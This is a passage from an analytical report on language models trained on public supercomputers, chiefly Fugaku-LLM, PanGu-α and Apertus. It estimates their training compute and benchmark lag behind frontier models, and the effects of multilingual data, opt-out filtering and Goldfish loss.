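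Pretraining took about two months. If all 13,824 nodes ran throughout, they used about 20 million node-hours, twice as many as originally planned, to do a quarter of the planned operations. They would have averaged about 6% of peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic, so they were probably stopped or doing other work for some of that time.

LLM-jp's first model had the same number of parameters as the model trained on Fugaku, which has no GPUs, but was trained almost twice as fast, measured in tokens per day. LLM-jp used 96 A100 GPUs on mdx to process almost 300 billion tokens in 26 days, while Fugaku's 13,824 nodes took about 60 days to process 380 billion.

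The Next Platform suggested that all of Fugaku could train a model with perhaps 150 billion parameters. Even if speed rose in proportion to the number of nodes, two months on the entire machine would provide about 3.4 × 10^23 operations, slightly more than the compute used to train GPT-3 and about 1/59 of that used for GPT-4. RIKEN would have had to stop all other work on the machine during the run.

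Fugaku-LLM averaged 5.5 on Japanese MT-Bench, which Tokyo Tech's *Release of "Fugaku-LLM"* (2024) describes as the best result among open models trained on original data produced in Japan. The announcement gives no scores for closed models, so it can't be used to calculate how long after them Fugaku-LLM reached the same score. It justifies the project by the worldwide shortage of GPUs, the value of Japanese-made processors and the lessons for designing Fugaku's successor, none of which requires a near-frontier model.

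### PanGu-α on the Peng Cheng Cloud Brain

PanGu-α is the strongest evidence that a model trained on a public machine has come near the frontier. Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state research laboratory in Shenzhen, built it with Huawei. They published it in April 2021, 11 months after GPT-3 and 15 months before BLOOM. Its largest version has 207 billion parameters, 32 billion more than GPT-3.

Peng Cheng Laboratory's *PanGu-α Introduction* states that the whole training process ran on the laboratory's own machine, Peng Cheng Cloud Brain II. *Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System of the Peng Cheng Cloud Brain* (Gao, 2020) describes the laboratory's computing power as a resource for the wider AI community. PanGu-α therefore appears to count as a model trained on a public supercomputer, but the project also depended on Huawei, which supplied the Ascend 910 chips and the training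 software.

Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *PanGu-α*, do not give a clear total for the tokens that the largest model saw. Their figures allow two calculations:

- **Training steps:** The model took 130,000 steps with 2,048 sequences each and 130,000 with 1,024, and every sequence had 1,024 tokens. That makes about 409 billion tokens.
- **Text sources:** Multiplying the size of each source by the number of times the model went through it, then adding the results, gives about 318 billion tokens.

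These totals imply between 4.0 × 10^23 and 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.3 to 1.6 times GPT-3's compute. But the figures for the text sources are inconsistent. The share and number of passes given for e-books imply a total of about 100 billion tokens, while those for public datasets imply about 900 billion. With 100 billion tokens, PanGu-α would have used about 40% of GPT-3's compute.

PanGu-α passes the compute mark, although it may not have used more compute than GPT-3. Measured against GPT-3, the largest known run, its compute ratio would exceed 10 only if it had seen fewer than about 25 billion tokens. It saw about 150 billion tokens from web text alone, based on 0.85 passes through 176 billion tokens.

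The team did not fully train the largest version. Training started on 2,048 chips and continued on 1,024 so that the team could use the rest for other experiments. Prediction error was still falling when training ended, and Zeng and colleagues describe their models as "under-trained".

There is almost no evidence of how capable the 207-billion-parameter version was. The team ran its 16 main Chinese language tasks only on the versions with 2.6 and 13 billion parameters, and the 13-billion version scored about 3 points higher on average. For the largest version, the paper reports a lower prediction error than for the smaller ones and gives examples of poems, summaries and dialogue. The developers also judged that people would accept about 90% of the model's output in the kinds of writing it did best.

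The PanGu-α paper doesn't compare the model directly with GPT-3, which OpenAI trained mainly on English. Its equal-score lag therefore can't be calculated, and PanGu-α can't pass the mark for test scores. Compute alone isn't enough to match scores, since BLOOM used more compute than GPT-3 and still trailed it by 26 months in English. Like BLOOM, PanGu-α was trained on few tokens for its size, at most about two per parameter, so it probably also scored lower than its compute would suggest.

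### ERNIE 3.0 Titan and the limits of English records

The Chinese company Baidu also used chips at Peng Cheng Laboratory. *End-to-end Adaptive Distributed Training on PaddlePaddle* (2021) reports tests in which Baidu's software scaled a 260-billion-parameter ERNIE model to 1,920 of the laboratory's processors. *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (2021) describes training the model on Ascend 910 and Nvidia V100 clusters. The papers suggest that some of the training ran on a public machine, but they don't show how Baidu divided it between the clusters, so the model can't be classified.

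*GLM-130B* reports that its model beat ERNIE 3.0 Titan by about 24% on seven Chinese tests without worked examples. GLM-130B scored about the same as GPT-3 on MMLU. These results don't show how far ERNIE lagged behind the frontier, because the two comparisons used different tests in different languages.

English-language records of these projects are thin. *Trends in China's LLMs*, which covers 26 models released between 2020 and 2022, calls itself the first detailed study of large Chinese AI models. Outside researchers tested BLOOM, Teuken and EuroLLM, but the evidence for PanGu-α comes almost entirely from its developers. It is good evidence that a public machine hosted a run of roughly GPT-3's scale in 2021, but weak evidence of exactly how much compute the run used, and no evidence that the model matched GPT-3's ability. Later runs on Chinese public machines may be missing from English-language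 databases, so any conclusion that none came near the frontier is less certain for China than for Europe or Japan.

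## Apertus on Alps, 2025 and 2026

PanGu-α and BLOOM each used roughly as much compute as GPT-3. The larger of the two Apertus models used about 16 times as much as BLOOM, more than any other publicly trained model described so far. It comes from the Swiss AI Initiative, a research programme led by EPFL and ETH Zurich.

The initiative released Apertus in September 2025 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, along with copies of each model saved during training. Hernández-Cano and colleagues call the 70B version the first fully open model of its scale. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the Swiss telecoms company Swisscom offered it to business customers from the day of release.

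### Training compute

Both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 40% of them in languages other than English. For the 70B model, the operation count gives:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The 8B model took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, still almost twice as much as BLOOM.

In the 70B run, each GH200 chip in Alps processed about 723 tokens a second. Over 6 million GPU-hours, that comes to 15.6 trillion tokens, within 4% of the published token count. A GH200, like an H100, peaks at about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the chips ran at about 29% of their peak, close to the bottom of Epoch AI's usual range.

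The length of the run fits too. The team trained the 70B model on 2,048 chips for the first 4.4 trillion tokens, then doubled both the number of chips and the amount of text in each training step. At 723 tokens a second per chip, the first part would take 34 days and the remaining 10.6 trillion tokens another 41, or about two and a half months without interruptions. The actual run took roughly three months.

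The team had planned to stop at 9 trillion tokens. It could continue because of how it set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Many developers lower the rate gradually over the whole run, so they have to decide in advance when to stop. The Apertus team kept the rate constant and lowered it only in a final phase, called the cooldown, which it could start at any time.

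### Distance from the largest runs

GPT-4 came out two and a half years before Apertus 70B and used about three times as much training compute. Grok 4, which had the largest known training run when Apertus came out, used about 80 times as much as Apertus. If the compute of the largest runs grows fivefold a year, that gap puts Apertus 2.7 years behind. The lag would be 3.2 years at fourfold growth and 2.4 years at sixfold.

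Earlier training runs support that estimate. Apertus used more compute than Google's PaLM, from April 2022, and less than GPT-4, from March 2023. The frontier therefore passed Apertus's level of compute between 30 and 41 months before Apertus was released.

Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute is uncertain, but even the lower figure of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP is 56 times Apertus's, far above the near-frontier limit of 10. Most of the strongest models of 2023 to 2025 were closer, using up to about ten times as much compute as Apertus.

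Apertus came 38 months after BLOOM. Over that period, the compute of the largest publicly trained model grew about 2.4-fold a year, while that of the largest known run grew more than fivefold a year. The largest known run in BLOOM's time used 6.5 times as much compute as BLOOM. Apertus used far more compute than BLOOM but was much further behind the largest run of its own time.

Better methods made up for some of the missing compute. Before the main run, Hernández-Cano and colleagues replaced several parts of a standard Llama-style design, including the optimizer, the rule that turns prediction errors into changes to the parameters. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with each design on 100 billion tokens. The new design reached the old one's final error with 30–40% fewer tokens.

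The Apertus team also replayed the first 20,000 steps of OLMo 2's training with the Apertus design, using exactly the same text. It reached the same error with 46% fewer tokens at 1 billion parameters and 30% fewer at 7 billion. If savings of that size carried over to 70 billion parameters, the 70B run was equivalent to a 10^25 FLOP run with the older design, about half of GPT-4's compute. But private developers improved their methods in the same years, so the savings do little to close the gap with the models of 2025. The experiments were also small and did not reveal a problem that occurred in the 70B run.

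### Test scores and equal-score lag

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the instruction-tuned 70B model with other publicly downloadable models. The table gives percentage scores for Meta's Llama 3.3, which has the same number of parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which has fewer than half as many.

| Test | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.6 | 87.5 | 83.7 |
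| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.6 | 59.6 | 56.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 30.8 | 60.3 | 69.2 |

Apertus trailed both models by a wide margin, and on the two harder tests it scored about half as high as either. The equal-score lag is counted from the first frontier model to reach each of these scores.

| Test | First frontier model known to score at least as high | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
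| MMLU | GPT-3.5, November 2022 (70.0%) | 33 |
| GPQA | GPT-4, March 2023 (33%) | 30 |
| MATH | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 (36% on the hardest questions) | at least 22 |

The lag measured on MMLU is the most reliable. It would grow to 41 months if PaLM's 69.3%, from April 2022, counted as a tie with Apertus. Falcon-180B scored 70.6% two years before Apertus, using 60% as much compute, but the two were tested under different protocols, so a one-point gap is meaningless.

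GPQA gives a less reliable estimate of the lag. Apertus scored less than 6 points above the 25% expected from guessing, which is too little to tell whether it was two or three years behind. The frontier scores are also for GPQA Diamond, and the Swiss team may have used a different version of the test.

The MATH figure is a minimum because the frontier scores cover only the hardest questions. GPT-4 Turbo would probably have scored at least as well on the whole collection. An earlier model may also have passed 30.8%.

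Apertus 70B therefore misses the compute mark by a factor of eight and the test-score mark by at least ten months on every test. Its release also gave users with harmful aims little they couldn't get elsewhere, because Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 were already available and much better at science and mathematics.

### Why a model of the same size did better

Compute in the final training run doesn't explain the gap between Apertus 70B and Llama 3.3. Meta reportedly trained Llama 3 70B, a model of the same size, on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to the same 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If Llama 3.3 had similar pretraining, it scored 18 points higher on MMLU with about the same compute.

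Most of that gap existed before post-training, as base Apertus 70B trailed base Llama 3.1 70B by 11 points. The other 7 points appeared after post-training, but this split is approximate because the team used a different protocol for post-trained models.

The training text probably accounts for part of the pretraining gap, since the developers used 40% of the tokens for languages other than English and left out pages whose owners had opted out of AI training. The developers suspected that the learning rate contributed to the gap.

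At a high learning rate, a model's parameters keep overshooting their best values. As the rate falls in the cooldown, they settle, and the prediction error usually drops sharply. The 8B model's error did so, but the 70B model's kept falling at about the same pace as before, and its benchmark scores didn't jump either. The 70B model's peak learning rate was 1.0 × 10^-5, one-eleventh of the 8B model's.

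Hernández-Cano and colleagues' main hypothesis is that this peak learning rate was too low and that the model was still learning from its latest mixture of text when the cooldown began. Very small updates leave little overshooting to correct, but the model also makes less progress in a fixed number of steps. The 70B model trained on its last 10.6 trillion tokens with twice as much text in each step but no increase in the learning rate, which has an effect similar to lowering the rate and may have made the problem worse.

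The hypothesis would also explain why the 70B model was only modestly better than the 8B one, despite having almost nine times the compute.

Developers usually avoid such mistakes by finding the best rate for several small models and deriving a rule for how it should change with size. Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that the project's tight schedule left no time to establish such a rule or to try more values at full scale. The compute ratio does not count these experiments. A public team can have enough chips for one large run but lack the time and chips to work out how best to do it.

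The team tested the hypothesis the following year, while preparing Apertus 1.5. They went back to a copy of the 70B model saved before the cooldown, continued training on the same data and compared several peak learning rates (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). Twice the original rate worked best, so they concluded that the original was probably too low.

That is good evidence that the 70B model could have learned faster late in its run, but it doesn't show how many points a higher learning rate from the beginning would have added. Small experiments on learning rates can also mislead. They favoured doubling the 8B model's rate too, but when the team did so in the real run, the model got worse at handling text and the team had to restart with the old rate. The failed run had also accidentally left out some of the English, mathematics and code text, so the higher rate may not have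 been the only cause.

Post-training explains more of the gap on mathematics. In 2025 the team fine-tuned Apertus on example conversations and then trained it to prefer better answers, but did no reinforcement learning on mathematics or code. Such reasoning training can make up for a good deal of missing pretraining, so skipping it hurt a team already short of compute.

### Apertus 1.5

The initiative released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, again in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). Public AI offers the models to users outside Switzerland. The new version accepts images and audio, although Public AI calls the speech feature experimental. It can also work through a problem step by step before answering, and it handles four times as much text at once as the first version.

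The team made these models by continuing to pretrain the 2025 ones, with 4 trillion more tokens for the 8B and 2 trillion more for the 70B. The extra pretraining took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP for the 70B, which raised its total by 13% to 7.1 × 10^24. GPT-4 had used almost three times that total 40 months earlier, and Grok 4 had used 70 times that total.

Just over half of the 2 trillion tokens were plain text. The rest came mostly from images and sound, which the team converted into tokens so that the model could process them like words. A separate program replaces each block of 16 by 16 pixels with one of 131,072 codes, so an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens. Another program turns each second of sound into 40 tokens.

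Training then went through three main stages:

1. The model learned to predict text, image and sound tokens from separate collections of each.
2. It trained on images with captions and recordings with transcripts, as well as more text, but had to predict only the text.
3. In the cooldown, it trained on higher-quality text and on more mathematics and code.

A final stage accustomed the model to long documents.

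The coarse image codes in Apertus 1.5 save computation but lose detail. An earlier version of the image program used four times as many tokens per image and reproduced documents and charts more accurately. Xu and colleagues think the coarse codes probably explain why Apertus 1.5 trails other open models at reading text in images.

The 70B model did little better than the 8B on images and sound. Xu and colleagues blame the low learning rate of the original run, which limited how fast the model could adapt. They also blame the shortened training, since they cut the 70B run to half its planned length to free chips for the next Apertus model.

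#### Reinforcement learning and borrowed reasoning

Apertus 1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning, which the first version had lacked. The team assembled 349,300 practice problems, including 100,000 in mathematics and about 37,000 in programming. A program checked each mathematical answer, and code earned a reward only if it passed every test. The 8B model's scores were still rising when this training stopped, so a longer run might have raised them further.

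The team also used worked solutions to teach the models to reason. It took some from public collections and generated others with open-weight models from Moonshot, Alibaba, Google and MiniMax. As with EuroLLM-22B, the training compute figure, 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP, excludes the compute those companies used to train their models, so it understates the computing behind Apertus 1.5's reasoning.

In an experiment with the 8B model, worked solutions raised mathematics scores by 7 to 18 points when the model reasoned before answering, but lowered its scores for following instructions by 12 to 14 points. About a quarter of the model's attempts at reasoning ended in endless repetition. The team therefore had a trial model attempt each problem eight times, and supplied a worked solution only if every attempt failed.

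The models learned to use software tools from examples alone, because the servers that ran the tools were too slow for reinforcement learning. Swiss AI's information page for *Apertus v1.5 8B* advises users not to combine tool use with step-by-step reasoning.

#### Scores of the new version

The information page at release listed dozens of tests but no results. Xu and colleagues published a technical report in October 2026. They write that the new models beat their predecessors on nearly every test, and that reasoning before answering raised the 8B model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points. They claim first place mainly for the 8B model, which they rank above all other fully open models of its class on knowledge and on following instructions. They say it also beat every open-weight model in the comparison on following instructions.

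That last result is weaker than it looks because the model had practised the kinds of instruction used in the test. IFEval measures whether answers obey checkable instructions, such as a word limit. The team included instructions from IFEval and other sources in its training prompts, though it removed training examples that closely resembled test questions. The 8B model's score rose from 80.2% after fine-tuning to 89.6% after reinforcement learning and preference training.

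The information page describes Apertus's performance as comparable to that of other models of similar size. Xu and colleagues are more cautious, saying that fully open models in general still trail open-weight ones. None of these claims specifies how long after frontier models Apertus reached the same scores.

Apertus 1.5 would need to score above 70% on GPQA to be less than 12 months behind the frontier in July 2026, because OpenAI's o1-preview had reached that level 22 months earlier. The first Apertus 70B scored 30.6%. If the new model gained 20 points, as much as the largest mathematics gain that Xu and colleagues report from reasoning, it would score about 51%, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had passed 25 months earlier. Apertus 1.5 is therefore very unlikely to pass the test-score mark, and it cannot pass the compute mark because its compute ratio is at least 70.

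### What the developers were aiming for

Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, one of the project's three leads, said in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". He described the aim as transparent AI that organisations can build on with confidence.

Some early uses of Apertus don't obviously need a frontier model. The canton of Ticino translates sensitive government documents with it to avoid sending them to a commercial provider, according to EPFL. Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, runs the model on its own equipment to search transcripts of the cantonal parliament.

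But the developers also set themselves a capability goal. Xu and colleagues write that Apertus exists to close the gap between fully open models and open-weight ones. The first version fell well short of that goal, since Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 beat it easily. A year after the launch, *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026), published by the Swiss broadcaster SWI swissinfo.ch, reports practical uses and more than four million downloads, but also weaknesses on key tasks that limit the model's competitiveness.

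Apertus 2 will be a better test of what the team has learned, because it can use the right learning rate from the start. Public AI wrote in July 2026 that the model would arrive "in months, not years". Its training would need about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, eight times as much as the first 70B run, to come within a factor of ten of Grok 4's training compute.

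## Allowing for language coverage and data rules

Supporters of publicly trained models can object that the comparisons so far are unfair. Public teams set out, as their funders asked, to serve many languages and to respect the rights of those who own their training text. Most of the tests are in English and none measures whether the training data was used lawfully, so a model may score badly partly because its developers pursued these goals.

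The objection rests on two claims. The first is that language coverage and data rules lower a model's general scores, so the developers chose to accept part of the lag. The second is that public models lead in the areas they were built for. Apertus offers the best evidence on both, because its developers published enough detail to estimate how much each aim affected its scores.

### Leaving out websites that opted out

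Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to specify what automated crawlers may collect. Since mid-2023, many have used it to block AI companies. Developers who respect these files usually check them only when they crawl a site, so a page collected in 2019 stays in the dataset even if its owner objected in 2024.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied sites' robots.txt files from January 2025 to all text collected since 2013. They checked the million English and million non-English domains that had contributed the most text, and removed any site that blocked at least one AI crawler on their list. If they couldn't retrieve a site's file, they kept the site's text. The filter removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages.

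Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how much such a filter lowers a model's scores. The three leads of Apertus supervised the study, so the researchers have an interest in the result. The paper defines the data compliance gap as the difference in scores between two models that differ only in whether their training text includes the opted-out sites.

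The main experiment compared pairs of 1.5-billion-parameter models, each trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens of English educational web pages. The filtered dataset was 8% smaller, but both models in a pair saw the same number of tokens, so the experiment measures the effect of losing particular sources rather than of having less text.

The filter made no measurable difference to general knowledge. Across ten general tests, the compliant model averaged 42.8% and the non-compliant model 42.5%. The compliant model led only because of WinoGrande, where it scored 57.5% against 52.2%. On the other nine tests, the non-compliant model was ahead by 0.3 points on average. Both scored 32.0% on MMLU.

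One reason is that other sites republish much of the blocked text. After filtering, the share of documents that shared a long word-for-word passage with the New York Times fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%. Fan and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that removed 1,158 news publishers, which cut another 4% of the tokens. The average barely changed, to 42.6%.

The team did find losses in narrower areas, including medicine. The compliant model was worse at facts that appear in tables and lists, and at spotting statements altered to mislead it. In a second experiment, the team took a compliant model that had already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without the blocked medical sites. On PubMedQA, a set of questions based on biomedical papers, the model scored 63.0% with the sites and 61.4% without them. On a set of public-health and science claims,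 it scored 46.9% with them and 44.5% without.

Adding blocked news or mathematics sites instead moved those two scores by at most 1.1 points, so the medical effect is probably real. It is also large for so little text, since the main blocked medical sites held only about 10 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the dataset.

Nobody has run this experiment at the size of Apertus. Each model trained from scratch took 9 × 10^20 FLOP by the operation count, and Apertus 70B took 7,000 times as much. Results from small models may also understate the effect of missing sources. A model that scores 32% on MMLU, not far above guessing, has learned so little that missing a source can't lower its score much. Larger models memorise more, and Fan and colleagues leave open whether the gap widens with size.

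One later result suggests that developers can find good replacements for restricted text. OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) reports that MixtureVitae, a dataset of permissively licensed text that the project helped build, matches or beats two leading datasets that are not limited to permissively licensed text. This is the project's own claim, and the update gives no scores.

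### Training a model not to recite

Apertus's developers also tried to stop the model from reproducing its training text word for word. In ordinary pretraining, the training program scores the model's prediction of every token. With the method that Apertus used, called Goldfish loss, the program skips some of them:

loss = −(1 / |G|) × Σ Gᵢ × log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. Whether a token is skipped depends on the 50 tokens before it, so the same tokens are skipped whenever a passage is repeated. The model is never trained to predict those tokens, so if it starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess them and soon departs from the original.

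Apertus's training program skipped one token in 50 when computing the loss, or about 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024), which introduced the method, tested a version that skipped one in four. Trained on the same amount of text, that model predicted worse than an ordinary one, but the two were similar when trained on the same number of counted tokens. *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025), which proposes a rival technique, also found that prediction got worse as the program skipped more tokens.

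The method therefore wastes a share of training compute roughly equal to the share of tokens it skips. For Apertus that is 2%, and at fivefold growth a year, the compute used in the largest runs grows by that much in about five days. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested Apertus's settings on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found scores comparable to or better than those from ordinary training. The gains may be due to chance, but the results show no sign of a substantial drop in scores.

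The method mostly worked. The developers planted passages from old books in the training text, some of them 128 times, then gave the model the beginning of each and compared its continuation with the original. The overlap was no greater than for books the model had never seen. Of 10,672 passages, the model largely reproduced 22, all from widely copied works such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. Web copies of these works differ in details such as line breaks, which affect what the program skips, so the model could learn from one copy tokens that were skipped in another.

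### Dividing the tokens among languages

Language coverage takes a far larger share of the training budget than either data rule. In a run of fixed length, every added token of Finnish or Hindi replaces a token of English, code or mathematics.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues list the text sources available in each of the five stages of Apertus's pretraining. If the program drew on them in proportion to their size, the 15 trillion tokens consisted of about:

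- 8.4 trillion tokens of English web text
- 5.8 trillion tokens in other languages
- 0.8 trillion tokens of code and mathematics

The middle figure is 38% of the total, close to the 40% that the developers report. This text covers 1,811 languages in roughly the proportions in which they occur on the web, so most of it is in widely written languages and there is very little in many of the others. Code and mathematics rose from about 3% of the text in the first stage to more than 10% in the last.

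In the worst case, the text in other languages taught Apertus nothing useful for a test in English. Only 9.2 trillion of its 15 trillion training tokens would then have been useful, which is equivalent to about 1.6 times less training compute. With compute growing fivefold a year, that is a delay of just under four months. The real delay should be smaller, because skills transfer between languages, as they did from English to Finnish in Poro.

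Controlled experiments on the best mixture are few and small. In the EuroLLM team's test, on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the mixture with the least English did best. A test by Apertus's developers points the other way. They took a partly trained 1.5-billion-parameter model and finished its training on eight different mixtures of 100 billion tokens each. Replacing 30% of the standard mixture with DCLM-Edu, a set of high-quality English pages, cut the share of other languages from about 41% to 29%. The average score on English tests rose from 45.2% to 46.2%, and the multilingual score rose from 44.3% to 44.6%. The multilingual gain is small enough to be chance, but training on less text in other languages at the end did not lower the score.

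The quality of the text may matter as much as its language. Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 100 billion tokens of high-quality English web text into 36 languages for *MultiSynt/MT*. They then used LUMI to train models of about 2 billion parameters, some on the translations and others on text originally written in each language. Averaged over Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translations needed 28 billion tokens to match the score that the models trained on original text reached after 100 billion. When both had trained on 100 billion tokens, the models trained on translations scored about 15% higher.

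Those scores didn't cover Norwegian idiom and local knowledge, and on tests of these, the models trained on original text did better than those trained on translations. Idahl and colleagues trained each model only once, and their two datasets differed in quality as well as origin, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of translation. They also compared sources of text rather than shares of languages in the training data.

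OpenEuroLLM has come closest to testing language shares directly. It trained a range of 2-billion-parameter models on 4 trillion tokens each to find the best proportion of each language. Its March 2026 update gives no numbers, so there is still no public estimate of how many points a model loses on English benchmarks when other languages make up a given share of its training data.

### Scores in the languages Apertus was built for

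If covering many languages lowered Apertus's scores in English, it should lead in other languages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the pretrained models in English and in other languages. The table gives scores in per cent for Apertus 70B and three others. OLMo 2 32B is fully open but centred on English, so it serves as a control. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B are open-weight models of about Apertus's size.

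| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, in English | 65.2 | 71.9 | 75.9 | 83.3 |
| Global-MMLU, the same kind of question in 15 languages | 58.2 | 57.4 | 69.8 | 77.0 |
| INCLUDE, regional knowledge in 44 languages | 57.0 | 50.6 | 64.1 | 69.7 |
| INCLUDE V2, the same in 45 more languages | 38.5 | 37.5 | 43.7 | 44.5 |
| SwitzerlandQA, Swiss knowledge in five languages | 60.2 | 62.4 | 68.6 | 72.7 |
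| XCOPA, everyday cause and effect in several languages | 69.8 | 60.1 | 66.7 | 68.2 |

Apertus has the highest XCOPA score of any model in the comparison, including the open-weight ones. It also beats every other fully open model on both INCLUDE tests, though by only a point on the second. Training on languages other than English brought some benefit on these tests.

But Llama and Qwen beat Apertus on all the other rows. Apertus is 10.7 points behind Llama on MMLU. The gap is slightly wider on Global-MMLU, which covers more languages, at 11.6 points, but it shrinks to 7.1 points on INCLUDE. Even OLMo 2, the English-centred control, scores 2 points higher than Apertus on Swiss knowledge.

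From the English MMLU row to the 15-language row, scores fall by 14.5 points for OLMo 2, 7.0 for Apertus and 6.1 for Llama. Apertus is much more evenly capable across languages than OLMo 2, which was built for English, but no more so than Llama, a commercial open-weight model.

Post-training improved Apertus's position somewhat. The instruction-tuned 70B model scored 67.2% on SwitzerlandQA, the best result among fully open models and above Qwen3-32B's 65.6%, but below Llama 3.3 70B's 74.3%. On a multilingual version of HellaSwag, Apertus had the highest score of any model tested, 55.3% against 53.8% for Llama 3.3. But on INCLUDE, Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 62.7% to Apertus's 58.2%, with about a sixth as many parameters.

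These tests include no closed model, so they don't give a direct equal-score lag, but they do give a minimum lag for some abilities. Llama 3.1 came out about 13 months before Apertus and did better on Global-MMLU, INCLUDE and SwitzerlandQA. The frontier models of that time were probably at least as good as Llama in languages other than English, so Apertus probably trailed the frontier by more than 12 months on these tests, which its developers chose to suit its purpose.

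#### Romansh

Apertus has its clearest lead in Romansh, the smallest of Switzerland's four official languages. Romansh has several written forms, and *Expanding the WMT24++ Benchmark* (2025) describes a translation test covering six of them. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used a preliminary version to compare Apertus with Llama 3.3 70B on translating between Romansh and German, and report that Apertus did better in every comparison.

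Apertus still has a long way to go in Romansh. The test uses BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and phrases it shares with a human one. For Vallader, a form of Romansh, Apertus's best score was 38.6 when translating into German but only 12.2 when translating from German. Scores in different languages aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests the model reads Romansh much better than it writes it.

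Apertus was compared on Romansh with only one other model, which Meta had not built for the language. The comparison included no closed models or specialised translation systems. Apertus may be the best downloadable model for Romansh, but there is no evidence that it beats the frontier. The evidence is stronger that Poro and EuroLLM, which came closest to the best systems in translation, lead in something they were designed for.

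### How much of the gap the aims explain

The smaller Apertus model helps to separate the effects of language coverage and data rules from those of the problems in the 70B run. Its developers trained it on the same number of tokens, with the same data rules and a similar mixture of languages, but without the learning-rate problem that probably held back the larger model. The table compares it with the smaller OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 models, again before post-training.

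| Model | MMLU (%) | Global-MMLU (%) | INCLUDE (%) | MMLU gain of the larger version (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 61.6 | 55.3 | 54.8 | 3.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 60.5 | 41.1 | 33.8 | 11.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4 | 52.1 | 48.8 | 12.5 |

The results at this size largely support the objection. Apertus 8B is less than 2 points behind Llama on English MMLU, but leads it by 3 points on Global-MMLU and 6 on INCLUDE. It also beats OLMo 2 7B, an English-centred model, in English. Qwen2.5 7B scores higher than Apertus 8B on MMLU (71.9%) and Global-MMLU (60.3%), but slightly lower on INCLUDE.

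The larger versions of OLMo 2 and Llama scored 11 to 13 points higher on MMLU than the smaller versions, while the larger Apertus scored less than 4 points higher. If Apertus 70B had gained as much, it would have scored about 73% or 74%, within 3 points of Llama 3.1 70B. By this estimate, language coverage and data rules account for about 2 of the 11 points between the two 70B models, and problems specific to the larger Apertus run account for the other 9.

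Two points may be too low an estimate of how much the aims reduced Apertus's English score. Its more efficient design saved about as large a share of tokens as the other languages took up, which may have hidden much of their effect. The reduction may also be greater for a larger model. A comparison with OLMo 2 32B suggests a larger reduction, since that model beat Apertus 70B by 6.7 points in English with fewer than half the parameters. It would have needed about 33 trillion training tokens to use as much compute as Apertus, and it almost certainly had far fewer. But the 6.7-point gap includes the effect of Apertus's low learning rate, so the aims probably reduced its English score by between 2 and 7 points. Nearly all of that reduction comes from language coverage, because the measured effect of the opt-outs and of Goldfish loss is close to zero.

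Apertus 70B fell about 7 points further behind Llama 3.3 70B after pretraining. Most of that is probably due to the quality and amount of post-training, but a rule excluding post-training examples with restrictive licences may have contributed. Nobody appears to have measured the rule's effect. The developers also removed the 5% of web documents that a classifier rated most toxic in each of nine languages, without a published estimate of the effect.

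A generous allowance for language coverage and data rules shortens Apertus 70B's equal-score lag only from 33 months to 30, still well over the near-frontier limit of 12. The allowance adds 7 points to its MMLU score for the loss these aims caused in pretraining, and another 7 by assuming the licence rule caused the whole post-training loss. That would raise the score from 69.6% to about 84%, which GPT-4 had passed 30 months before Apertus came out.

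OLMo 2 32B shows that giving up language coverage would not have closed the gap either. Its instruction-tuned version, released in March 2025, scored 77.9% on MMLU, a score GPT-4 had passed 24 months earlier, and 35.0% on GPQA, a score GPT-4 Turbo had passed 16 months earlier.

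## The engineering needed to train on a shared scientific machine

Following the data rules for Apertus caused trouble on Alps before training began. To check which websites had opted out, users fetched robots.txt files in bulk from inside the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which has a 400-gigabit-per-second outside connection. Internet providers raised alerts because the traffic resembled an attack meant to overload websites. Coles and colleagues write that if the providers had blocked the centre's addresses, researchers in other fields using the machine would have lost access to services they needed.

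The centre's engineers had run the individual parts of Alps in production before, but never all of them together under such a load. Large training runs are fragile because no chip can begin the next training step until all the chips have processed their share of the text and exchanged results. A slow chip delays thousands of others, and a crash on a single node (a server, which on Alps has four chips) stops the whole run.

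The engineers could change the AI nodes without disturbing the weather forecasters, because the forecasters use a separate partition of Alps. The AI partition had about 1,500 nodes during the Apertus run.

### The network

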